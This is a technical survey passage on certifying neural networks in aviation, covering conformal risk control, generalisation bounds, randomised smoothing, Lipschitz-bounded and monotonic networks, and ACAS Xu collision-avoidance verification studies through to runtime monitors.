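A box that cuts off one pixel of the runway counts as a miss in the coverage figure, just like a box in the wrong half of the image. Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no miss with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of the runway that lies outside the box. The loss must never increase as the output, here the box, grows. This share meets the condition, but a loss based on the usual overlap measure doesn't, because enlarging the box can reduce the overlap relative to the box's size.

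Let λ be the size of the margin and ℓᵢ(λ) the loss on calibration case i. Engineers choose the smallest λ for which

[ℓ₁(λ) + … + ℓₙ(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new case. Exchangeability then implies that the expected loss on the new case is at most α. With 999 images and α = 0.01, the losses can total at most 9. If each loss is either 0 or 1, this allows nine misses, as the 990th-score rule does. Zouzou and colleagues cite earlier work that applied risk control to detecting railway signals.

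An expected loss of 1% can mean that every box leaves out 1% of the runway, or that one box in a hundred leaves out all of it. The difference matters for a landing system, so the choice of loss is part of the specification.

### Shifted data

If conditions in service differ from those in the calibration set, new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the proof no longer applies. Several methods recover part of the guarantee, but each requires additional knowledge.

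When engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can weight the calibration cases to match. Suppose fog makes up 1% of the calibration set but 10% of flights in service, and errors within each kind of weather stay the same. Each fog case then gets a weight of 10 and each clear case a weight of 0.91. The threshold is the smallest q for which scores up to q carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, including the new input's weight. With 10 fog cases among 999 and α = 0.01, a new input in fog takes up almost all of the 1% of weight allowed above the threshold, so the threshold becomes the largest calibration score. If the calibration set contains no fog cases, weighting cannot help.

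A cruder rule requires only a limit on how much the data distribution changes. If the probability of every event differs by at most d between calibration and service, coverage falls by at most d. For d = 5 percentage points, a 99% guarantee becomes 94%. The main difficulty is justifying d before the component has flown.

To account for small input disturbances, including deliberate ones, engineers can raise q by the largest amount such a disturbance could add to the score. This requires a proven limit on the network's sensitivity, which some architectures provide by construction.

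Adaptive methods make no assumption about the data but need to learn the right answer after each prediction. They widen the sets after a miss and narrow them after a success:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The long-run miss rate approaches α even if conditions change all the time. With γ = 0.005 and a target of 1%, it is within about 0.2 percentage points of the target after 100,000 predictions. This suits forecasting better than landing, since the average permits a run of misses in a row and nobody can correct the first of them in time.

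### Why training data need a penalty

Calibration and testing both use data that the network has not seen. Generalisation bounds are meant to work without such data, by calculating an upper limit on the future error rate R from the training error rate R̂. Hoeffding's inequality cannot be applied to R̂ as it is to test results, because training selects a network for doing well on the same cases used to measure R̂. If the network had been fixed before the n training cases were seen, R would exceed R̂ by at most √[ln(1/δ) / 2n] with confidence 1 − δ. But a program could memorise every training example, make no errors on them and be worthless on anything else.

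If training chooses from M possible networks, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, and it becomes

R ≤ R̂ + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The ln M term loosens the bound for more flexible models. A network with P weights of 32 bits each can take at most 2³²ᴾ forms, so ln M is about 22P. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, and its developers trained it on about 13 million examples, so the term adds about 10 percentage points to the bound on the error rate. With 7 million weights and a million examples, it adds about 880 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it is true but uninformative, since an error rate can't exceed 100%.

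Classical theory measures the flexibility of a class of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a bound on the VC dimension of neural networks that grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights and to the square of the number of layers. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that a neural network's VC dimension is usually larger than the number of samples. The network could then have fitted any labels, so its success on the training data does not by itself prove that it will perform well on new data.

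*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) states the price as a sample size. A safety certificate fitted to N samples holds for all but a share α of new ones, with confidence 1 − δ, if

N ≥ (5/α) [ln(4/δ) + v ln(40/α)],

where v is the VC dimension of the functions considered. The table applies this formula to a 1% limit at 95% confidence and sets it beside a test on held-out data.

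| Evidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Held-out test without failures, network of any size | 299 |
| Training data, v = 10 | 44,000 |
| Training data, v = 13,000 | 54 million |
| Training data, v = 7 million | 29 billion |

A held-out test needs relatively little data because the network is fixed before testing begins, so the analysis doesn't have to account for how the network was chosen. A generalisation bound has an advantage only when data are so scarce that training needs all of them, or before training, when there is no network to test. It also offers no protection against shifted data, because it assumes that training and future cases come from the same distribution.

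### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The VC dimension depends only on what a network could have learned. Newer bounds also take account of what it did learn. PAC-Bayes bounds begin with a prior π, a probability distribution over networks that engineers choose before seeing the data. Training produces a second distribution ρ, typically the trained weights with some random noise added. One common version gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

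R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n],

where R(ρ) and R̂(ρ) are average error rates over networks drawn from ρ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far ρ has moved from π. If both are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, centred on the final weights w and the starting weights w₀, it equals ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ². A network that tolerates a lot of noise in its weights, and ends up near its starting point, pays a small penalty even if it has millions of weights. With 60,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000, the penalty is about 20 percentage points.

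This is a large improvement on a vacuous bound but still far from a target such as 10⁻⁴. The bound also applies to a network whose weights are redrawn at random for each input. An aircraft would carry a single network with fixed weights, and extending the bound to that network requires a further argument.

Compression bounds replace ln M with b ln 2, where b is the number of bits engineers need to write the trained network in a code they fixed beforehand. The penalty then depends on the length of that description, however large the space that training searched. To bring the penalty down to 5 percentage points with a million examples, the whole network must fit into about 900 bytes. The guarantee applies to the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

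### What the EASA projects found

One of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) two lines of work on generalisation is CoDANN, a pair of joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. The first project studied what guarantees a neural network can carry over to unseen data. The report on the second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), adds two conditions. First, developers must keep the test set out of the cycle of training and model selection, and must carefully control any comparison of several models on it, or they can invalidate the guarantee. Second, the system must check during operation that its inputs fit the distribution identified in development, which the report calls an essential prerequisite for performance on unseen data.

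MLEAP, a later project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, tested the bounds. Its final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), presents the contractors' views and does not bind the agency. The project began with six networks that classify small pictures of clothing. It measured performance by the loss used in training, where blind guessing gives about 2.3 and acceptable performance is below 1. Every bound was too high to be useful, although the networks did well on test data. The bounds were also a poor guide to design. Among the fully connected networks, selecting by the bounds would give the one with five layers, while selecting by validation results would give one with eleven.

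The contractors then turned to three aviation systems. For each system, the table gives the smallest of four bounds, calculated first from assumptions about the untrained network and then from the trained weights.

| System | Weights | Best bound before training | Best bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in aircraft | 7 million | 2,250 | 15 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 810 | 7 |
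| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

Only the ACAS Xu bounds are informative. According to an estimate in the EASA report, tight bounds for the two larger systems would require more than 10⁹ training examples. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones.

Even the ACAS Xu result is weaker than it looks, because the bound limits the average error in the scores, not errors in the choice of advisory. The contractors note that two scores may differ by only 1%, in which case an error of more than 0.2% in each score could change the advisory. A small average error can therefore still allow wrong advice in close encounters where two options have nearly equal scores. The contractors recommend using generalisation bounds together with other evidence, including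 simulation, statistical tests, error analysis and conformal prediction, and say that conformal prediction alone would not be enough either.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that, according to EASA's own guidance, generalisation bounds are typically too loose for large networks. For a network that replaces a lookup table, the paper proposes running the network on every table entry and storing each deviation. The system can then correct all of them, so the gap between known and future performance is zero for every input in the table. This method requires a complete table of right answers, which doesn't exist for camera images. It covers inputs between the table's grid points only if the system first rounds them to the grid.

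## Guarantees from added noise or a restricted architecture

Verifiers, sampled tests and conformal prediction work on a trained network. The remaining methods change the component, either by adding noise to its input or by restricting its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and the values their weights may take).

### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier f, the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To each value of the input x they add a separate, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to give to this noisy input. If that class has a probability p above one half, g gives the same answer for every input within the distance

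R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values.

The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose an attacker shifts x by a distance r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r as well. The only known fact about f is that it gives class A to a share p of the original cloud. Class A loses the most if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with A on the near side and another class beyond. For A to have the share p, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the shift, A's share is

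Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which falls to one half when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p leaves A a share at least as large, so A keeps its majority for every smaller shift. The proof needs no assumption about f, which can be a network of any size. Nor can a better proof enlarge the radius. For any shift longer than R, some base classifier has the same p and a smoothed version that changes its answer.

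Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it. The program uses the network to classify about 100 noisy copies of the input and guesses the winning class from the results. It then draws a fresh, larger sample and counts how many copies the network assigns to that class. The Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into a lower bound on p. If the bound is above one half, the program puts it into the formula. Otherwise, the program abstains.

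At σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, a sample in which 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree gives a lower bound on p of 0.989, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29 and R is about 1.15. If all 100,000 agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, and R is only about 1.9. This cap applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. Certifying a radius of 3 would take about 7 billion copies, all in agreement.

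Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that a false-certificate rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. But lowering the rate to one in a billion only reduces the radius in the example from 1.15 to 1.13. The statistics are also better justified than in ordinary testing, because the program draws the noise itself, which ensures that the samples come from the right distribution.

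### The price of smoothing

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, so an engineer who installs the base classifier f has no guarantee. The component therefore has to take votes in service too, though it needs fewer copies than certification does. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%. An attacker can also push an input towards a tie without leaving the certified radius, so the system needs a fallback for abstentions.

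Calculating a radius took them 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method almost ten times as fast, which passes the noise through a locally linearised copy of the network. The copy is an approximation, so an assessor should ask for a proven limit on its error before accepting the radii.

A Euclidean radius covers large changes to a few pixels but only small changes to many, so it suits some disturbances better than others. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, a radius of 1 covers a change of 255 steps in one pixel, 25 steps in each of 100 pixels or 8 steps in each of 1,000. If all d values of an input can change by up to ε, the distance can reach ε√d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a radius of 1.15 covers a change of about 5 steps to every value. An ImageNet picture of the usual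 size has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers a change of less than one step to each.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images of the same scene tolerate more noise. Doubling the width and height doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the radius could in principle double too. The per-pixel bound would then stay the same instead of shrinking. In practice, experimenters use values of σ up to about 1 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

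Choosing σ is a compromise, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows for one CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, based on 10,000 noisy copies of each picture.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

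The zeros come from the sampling cap, which is 3.2σ for 10,000 copies. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each picture. They proved that the certificate is valid if the chosen σ is constant within the radius, and formalised the proof in Lean. One component can then handle both small and large radii, with about 60% more computation. On ImageNet, though, a fixed σ chosen for a particular radius gave higher certified accuracy at every radius they list above zero.

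Most of the recent progress comes from removing the added noise before classification. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can clean a noisy picture in one step, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. The cleaned picture sometimes differs from the original in ways that mislead the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that causes such errors and trains the classifier on the results. Its ImageNet figures are the best in the table, which compares them with figures from 2019.

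| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (σ = 0.25) | 74% (σ = 0.5) |
| 1.0 | 37% (σ = 0.5) | 64% (σ = 0.5) |
| 2.0 | 19% (σ = 0.5) | 40% (σ = 1.0) |
| 3.0 | 12% (σ = 1.0) | 29% (σ = 1.0) |

The newer figures come from only 100 test pictures, so the true value for the method that scored 74% could be between about 64% and 82%. That range is too wide to distinguish the method reliably from its predecessor, which scored 68%, but the improvement since 2019 is clear.

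An average can also hide classes on which a model performs poorly. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites earlier work in which smoothing shrank the decision regions of some classes and made accuracy uneven across classes. It also cites versions of smoothing that certify robustness to image rotations and shifts, which are closer to the effects of a moving camera than independent pixel changes.

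### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Smoothing works by limiting how fast the vote can change. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Developers can also build such a limit into the network itself, which makes sampling unnecessary. A function F is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

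for all inputs x and x′. For a classifier, F is the list of class scores. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, and the difference between any two scores can change by at most √2 L per unit of distance. The prediction therefore cannot change within

R = margin / (√2 L).

A single run of the network gives the margin. The guarantee is deterministic and covers the whole input space. A Lipschitz-bounded network of any size therefore has a form of global robustness, which Katz and colleagues could check only for small networks.

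The constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. A ReLU layer never increases distances, so its constant is 1, and the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. In the small network used earlier to explain verifiers, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), each of the two linear layers stretches vectors by at most √2, so L = 2. At the centre of the input square y is 0, and no point of the square is more than √2 away, so y ≤ 2√2 ≈ 2.83. This is a little tighter than the bound of 3 from linear relaxation but not enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

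In deep networks the product is usually far too large. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 2 give a bound of about a million, even if no input is stretched nearly that much. Developers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1. They prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve all lengths, because layers that shrink distances also shrink the margins. A penalty during training pushes the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. The program can instead calculate the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), or take each training step along the set of orthogonal matrices.

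Training must also aim for large margins, or the certified distances will be correct but close to zero. But a large margin means little without a known Lipschitz constant. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's margin on a CIFAR-10 picture was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network guaranteed its answer up to a distance of 0.24.

Hu and colleagues' network LipNeXt has up to 2 billion weights. Its training steps stay within the set of orthogonal matrices. Instead of using convolutions, it shifts some of the values sideways by one position, which leaves the lengths of all vectors unchanged.

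| Images | Accuracy without disturbance | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

The best ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, so certifying a radius of 1 on ImageNet loses about half of the accuracy. Smoothing does much better at that radius, with 64% certified accuracy and 79% accuracy on undisturbed pictures, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and it needs thousands of runs per picture.

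The restriction itself doesn't force this loss. For any two-class classifier, the distance to the decision boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a function with L = 1 that gives the same answers. The difficulty is finding such a function by training and keeping the boundary far from the data. More data help, and the CIFAR-10 result above relied on artificially generated pictures. Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy, so large gains would take enormous amounts of data.

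Transformers are harder to certify this way. Attention multiplies tokens by each other, so its rate of change has no upper limit over all inputs. Researchers have built substitutes for attention that do have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The certificate also depends on the accuracy of L. The power method, a common algorithm, approaches a layer's constant from below, so a program that stops it early underestimates L and overestimates every radius. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the constant from above. They also describe flaws in one certifier's reference code. The flaws allowed a network to appear robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks found large numbers of adversarial inputs within the certified distance.

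### Monotonic networks

Some outputs should move in only one direction as an input increases. For example, estimated braking distance should never fall when speed rises and everything else stays the same. A monotonic network has this property by construction. The simplest design uses ReLU units and allows no negative weights, though the biases can have any sign. Increasing an input then cannot decrease the value of any unit in the first layer or any later layer, so the output cannot fall.

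This design can represent only curves that get steeper or stay straight, so it cannot fit a quantity that rises and then levels off. Adding units that compute min(x, 0) removes this restriction. Developers can also use a Lipschitz bound. If f falls by at most L for each unit of increase in an input xᵢ, then f(x) + Lxᵢ never falls as xᵢ rises. They can add such a term for selected inputs and let the output rise or fall with the others.

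Monotonicity makes other properties much easier to prove. If the output rises with every input, its smallest and largest values over a box lie at two opposite corners, so two runs of the network give exact bounds, however many layers it has. Monotonicity in only some of the inputs also helps. The output of the small network above never falls as x₁ rises, so its maximum over the square lies on the edge x₁ = 1. On that edge neither sum is negative, so y = (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

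The restriction rules out only wrong functions if the assumed relation is true, but if the relation is false, the network will make errors that no amount of data can correct, even though the proof of monotonicity will still be valid. The method is of little use for camera images, since no pixel should always push the answer in one direction.

### Output layers that enforce constraints

A final layer can also force the output into an allowed set. It can keep a single output between a and b by computing a + (b − a)s, where s is a sigmoid unit with values between 0 and 1. It can enforce several linear limits at once by replacing the network's output with the nearest point that satisfies all of them. For example, if two pumps may deliver at most 10 units together and the network outputs 8 and 6, the layer changes these to 6 and 4, the nearest allowed pair.

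The guarantee holds for every input and for any network in front of the layer, even an untrained one. The layer also need not reduce accuracy. If the limits describe a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the right answer lies in it, moving the output to the nearest allowed point never increases its distance from the right answer. Shrinking the output towards a fixed point inside the set until it meets the limits takes less computation, but may increase that distance.

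The limits can depend on the input. For the head-on encounters of ACAS Xu, where the system picks the advisory with the lowest score, a few lines of code could raise the score of "clear of conflict" above the others whenever the measurements fall within the region, so that the system never chooses it. A reviewer could then confirm the property by reading the code, without running a verifier. But the code would not improve the remaining answers, and the system would issue the network's next choice, which might be a turn in the wrong direction.

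The layer is also limited to enforcing conditions that a program can check from the component's inputs and outputs. For example, it can ensure that the box lies within the picture, but not that the box contains the runway, because the layer isn't given the runway's location.

### Design choices and later proofs

Urban and Miné found in their review that most formal methods for machine learning examine networks after training. Developers can therefore choose the most accurate network first and add properties to verify later. With the methods in this section, they must choose the properties earlier, and changing them usually means retraining the network.

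| Method | Chosen at design time | Work to certify | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier after training | Nothing, though certified training helps | Seconds to hours per property, possibly without an answer | Any condition on numerical inputs and outputs |
| Randomised smoothing | Noise level and number of votes | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input | Same class within a Euclidean distance, at a stated confidence |
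| Lipschitz bound | Type of layers and target radius | One run per input, once L is known | Limited change in output for a limited change in input |
| Monotonic network | Inputs concerned and direction | Check of the weights | Output never moves the wrong way |
| Constraint layer | Allowed set | Review of the layer's code | Output stays in the set |

Speed matters most if the system needs a certificate during operation. A Lipschitz-bounded network can provide a certified radius with every answer in real time. If an input has been disturbed and the original lies within that radius of it, the network would have given the original the same class. A verifier that may need 1,000 seconds per picture is usable only before deployment.

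Verifiers have the advantage when the set of inputs has a particular shape. For changes of up to 8/255 in each value of a CIFAR-10 picture, α,β-CROWN certified 35% of the test pictures. A Euclidean ball that contains all these changes needs a radius of 1.74, and at 1.75 the adaptive method of Sun and colleagues certified only 9%. The ball is a stronger requirement because it also contains much larger changes to a few pixels, but covering those changes has no benefit if the specification includes only the smaller set. Verifiers have the same advantage on the head-on region of ACAS Xu. A verifier can track the network's behaviour across such a region, while a Lipschitz bound allows for the fastest permitted change in every direction.

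Developers can combine these approaches. A constraint layer can enforce hard limits on the output, monotonicity can reduce checking a region to checking one of its edges, and a verifier can check the remaining properties. None of these methods can prove that a network recognises a runway, because nobody can specify that as a condition on pixels.

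## Case studies from aviation

Studies of the ACAS Xu networks began in 2017 with proofs about single advisories. Later studies analyzed whole encounters and found collisions, and others surrounded the networks with conventional code. The networks suit this work because each has only five inputs and because a lookup table already gives the intended answer. Few other aviation components have both advantages.

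### Ten properties of single advisories

Katz and colleagues used their solver Reluplex to check ten properties, some on a single network and others on nearly all 45, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear of conflict" scores below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
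| 2. "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5. "Strong right" if a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advisories in a particular region | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |
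| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Checking property 4 took about five minutes per network, while checking property 6 took 50 hours on one network of the same size.

The researchers chose these ten properties themselves. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) object that the properties have no explicit link to the collision-avoidance standard and are not enough for certification. Properties can also change as researchers reuse them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds how often random inputs violate property 2, but describes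 it as requiring that "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory, which would forbid the sensible advisory for a distant, slower intruder.

### Reachability over repeated decisions

ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second, so an encounter can involve more than a hundred decisions. Each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input. A proof that the aircraft stay apart has to cover this closed loop of network and aircraft.

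Let xₜ be the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft after t seconds, N the rule by which the networks choose an advisory, and F the equations of motion over one second. Leaving aside the previous advisory, which the real system also uses, the state changes as follows:

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, N(xₜ)).

Reachability analysis applies this step to a whole set of states. It starts from X₀, the set of all possible starting states, and calculates X₁, the set of states that can follow, then X₂, and so on. The system is safe up to time T if none of the sets X₀ to X_T contains a collision.

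Exact sets quickly become unmanageable. A set that straddles the boundary between two advisories splits into parts that move differently, and with five advisories the number of parts can grow up to fivefold each second. Most tools therefore replace each Xₜ with a larger, simpler set that contains it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a proof that the system avoids all forbidden states if none of the larger sets touches them. If one does, the analysis is inconclusive. The excess also tends to build up, since each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set.

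The problems in this field are still small. In one benchmark from *Closing the Loop*, a controller with three hidden layers of 100 units must keep four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 steps.

Some researchers have tried to verify the closed loop by checking single decisions. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out the region in which each advisory is safe to issue. They then used Reluplex to check networks trained on a simplified avoidance policy, and found thousands of cases in which a network issued an advisory outside its safe region.

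In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) calculated every way an encounter could develop for networks inspired by ACAS X. They proved the networks safe within set limits on how the aircraft move. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters and had to modify the controllers to restore the guarantee.

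### Collisions found by searching backwards

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the same 45 networks as the 2017 study, but started from collisions and worked back in time. They define a collision as two aircraft being within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They round the state of the two aircraft to a grid before passing it to a network, so a single run gives the advisory for every state in a grid cell. The search has four steps.

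1. Divide all collision states into small sets. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set and each advisory that could have led to it, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell that contains some of these earlier states, and keep the cells in which a network really issues that advisory.
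4. Repeat from the cells kept. The search stops when no cells remain, or when it reaches a cell more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where encounters begin.

If no set has any cells left, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches the start of an encounter, the program replays that encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the collision no longer occurs, the program makes the grid finer and searches again.

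The program usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the intruder still hit it. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds and ended just after the advisory changed from weak left to strong right. When the advisory changed, the angle to the intruder had jumped from −π to π, which represent the same direction, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

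These collisions don't contradict the 2017 proofs. The head-on property only rules out "clear of conflict", so a turn that comes too late or goes the wrong way can still satisfy it.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so a collision can't be blamed on noise or a slow pilot, but they weaken a proof of safety. In Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions*, Bak explains that a faster, hostile intruder can always turn towards the aircraft, so a collision may be unavoidable.

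A search with a finer grid proved safety for part of the operating domain, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million sets in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof holds only for the rounded system, so it would apply in service only if engineers also installed the rounding step. At 964.1 feet per second, just below that speed range, the original networks allowed a collision.

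Bak and Tran also measured how often simulation would have found collisions. For each of two situations, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the batch size used in earlier certification work. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the vertical gap closing during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so a single batch has a 93% chance of containing none. Under the zero-failure rule, a batch with no collisions bounds the collision rate at 2 in a million with 95% confidence. That bound would be correct, since the actual rate was about 5 in 100 million, but the engineers would not have learned that the networks can cause collisions. In all 150 million encounters with a closing vertical gap, no collision involved an aircraft faster than 343 feet per second.

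In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) checked ten closed-loop properties on the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude and proved the aircraft safe in every scenario. Both this result and Bak and Tran's apparently opposite one can be true, because the 2023 study started from chosen scenarios with some uncertainty in position, while Bak and Tran searched the whole range of speeds and directions. Only the wider search bears on whether the networks are fit for use.

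These methods also don't cover longer encounters if the analysis stops at a fixed time. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer remove the time limit by reusing proofs from control theory. Such a proof shows that a system stays safe forever if every action meets certain conditions. A verifier then only has to show that the network's actions always meet these conditions, which is again a property of single decisions.

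### A network tested in flight

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a study of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Cofer, of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, did the study with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev. Boeing had already flown the network in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, which is a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. It learned in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards or penalises the results of a program's actions. The simulator penalised coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder aircraft and rewarded returning to the route.

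No lookup table defines the right answer for this network, so the team derived a condition from geometry. At the 2,000-metre limit, the distance d between the aircraft changes at the rate

ḋ = vᵢ cos α − vₒ cos φ,

where vᵢ and vₒ are the speeds of the intruder and the aircraft, and α and φ are the angles between their directions of flight and the line from the aircraft to the intruder. The first term is the speed at which the intruder moves away along that line, and the second is the speed at which the aircraft follows.

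If the aircraft and the intruder fly equally fast and the intruder is on the right, the distance between them shrinks exactly when the aircraft turns right over the next second by more than the difference between their headings. This condition is linear in the network's inputs and output, so the verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can check it. The team considered only heading differences of less than 3 degrees, because beyond that no permitted turn changes whether the distance grows or shrinks.

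Marabou found a violation for every intruder direction sampled between 0 and 180 degrees. At the minimum distance, where avoiding the intruder matters most, the network could fail to turn away even though a safe turn was available, probably because the simulator seldom produced such situations during training.

The network also violated expectations in five of six typical encounters, including a head-on approach. It met them only when both aircraft flew in the same direction dangerously close together. At one of the five points checked for robustness, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs was enough to switch the network's output from a strong left turn to a right turn.

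The Marabou analysis covered single decisions, so the violations do not show that a real flight would reach those states. The team suggests working backwards from the violations, much as Bak and Tran did, and adding the resulting situations to the training data. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues analysed two Boeing systems with another verifier, Venus, and likewise obtained safe operating conditions or counterexamples.

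### Runtime monitors

For the flight demonstrations, Collins also built a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the network during operation and can override it. The network and a conventional backup planner each generate a plan to avoid the intruder. The monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether they stay far enough apart, and selects a plan. The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and a network with deliberate defects.

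A monitor can guarantee safety without any proof about the network. Let S be the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe for the rest of the encounter. The monitor accepts the network's action only if the next state is certain to be in S, and otherwise hands control to the backup. If the encounter starts in S, the aircraft stays safe because the network can never take it out of S.

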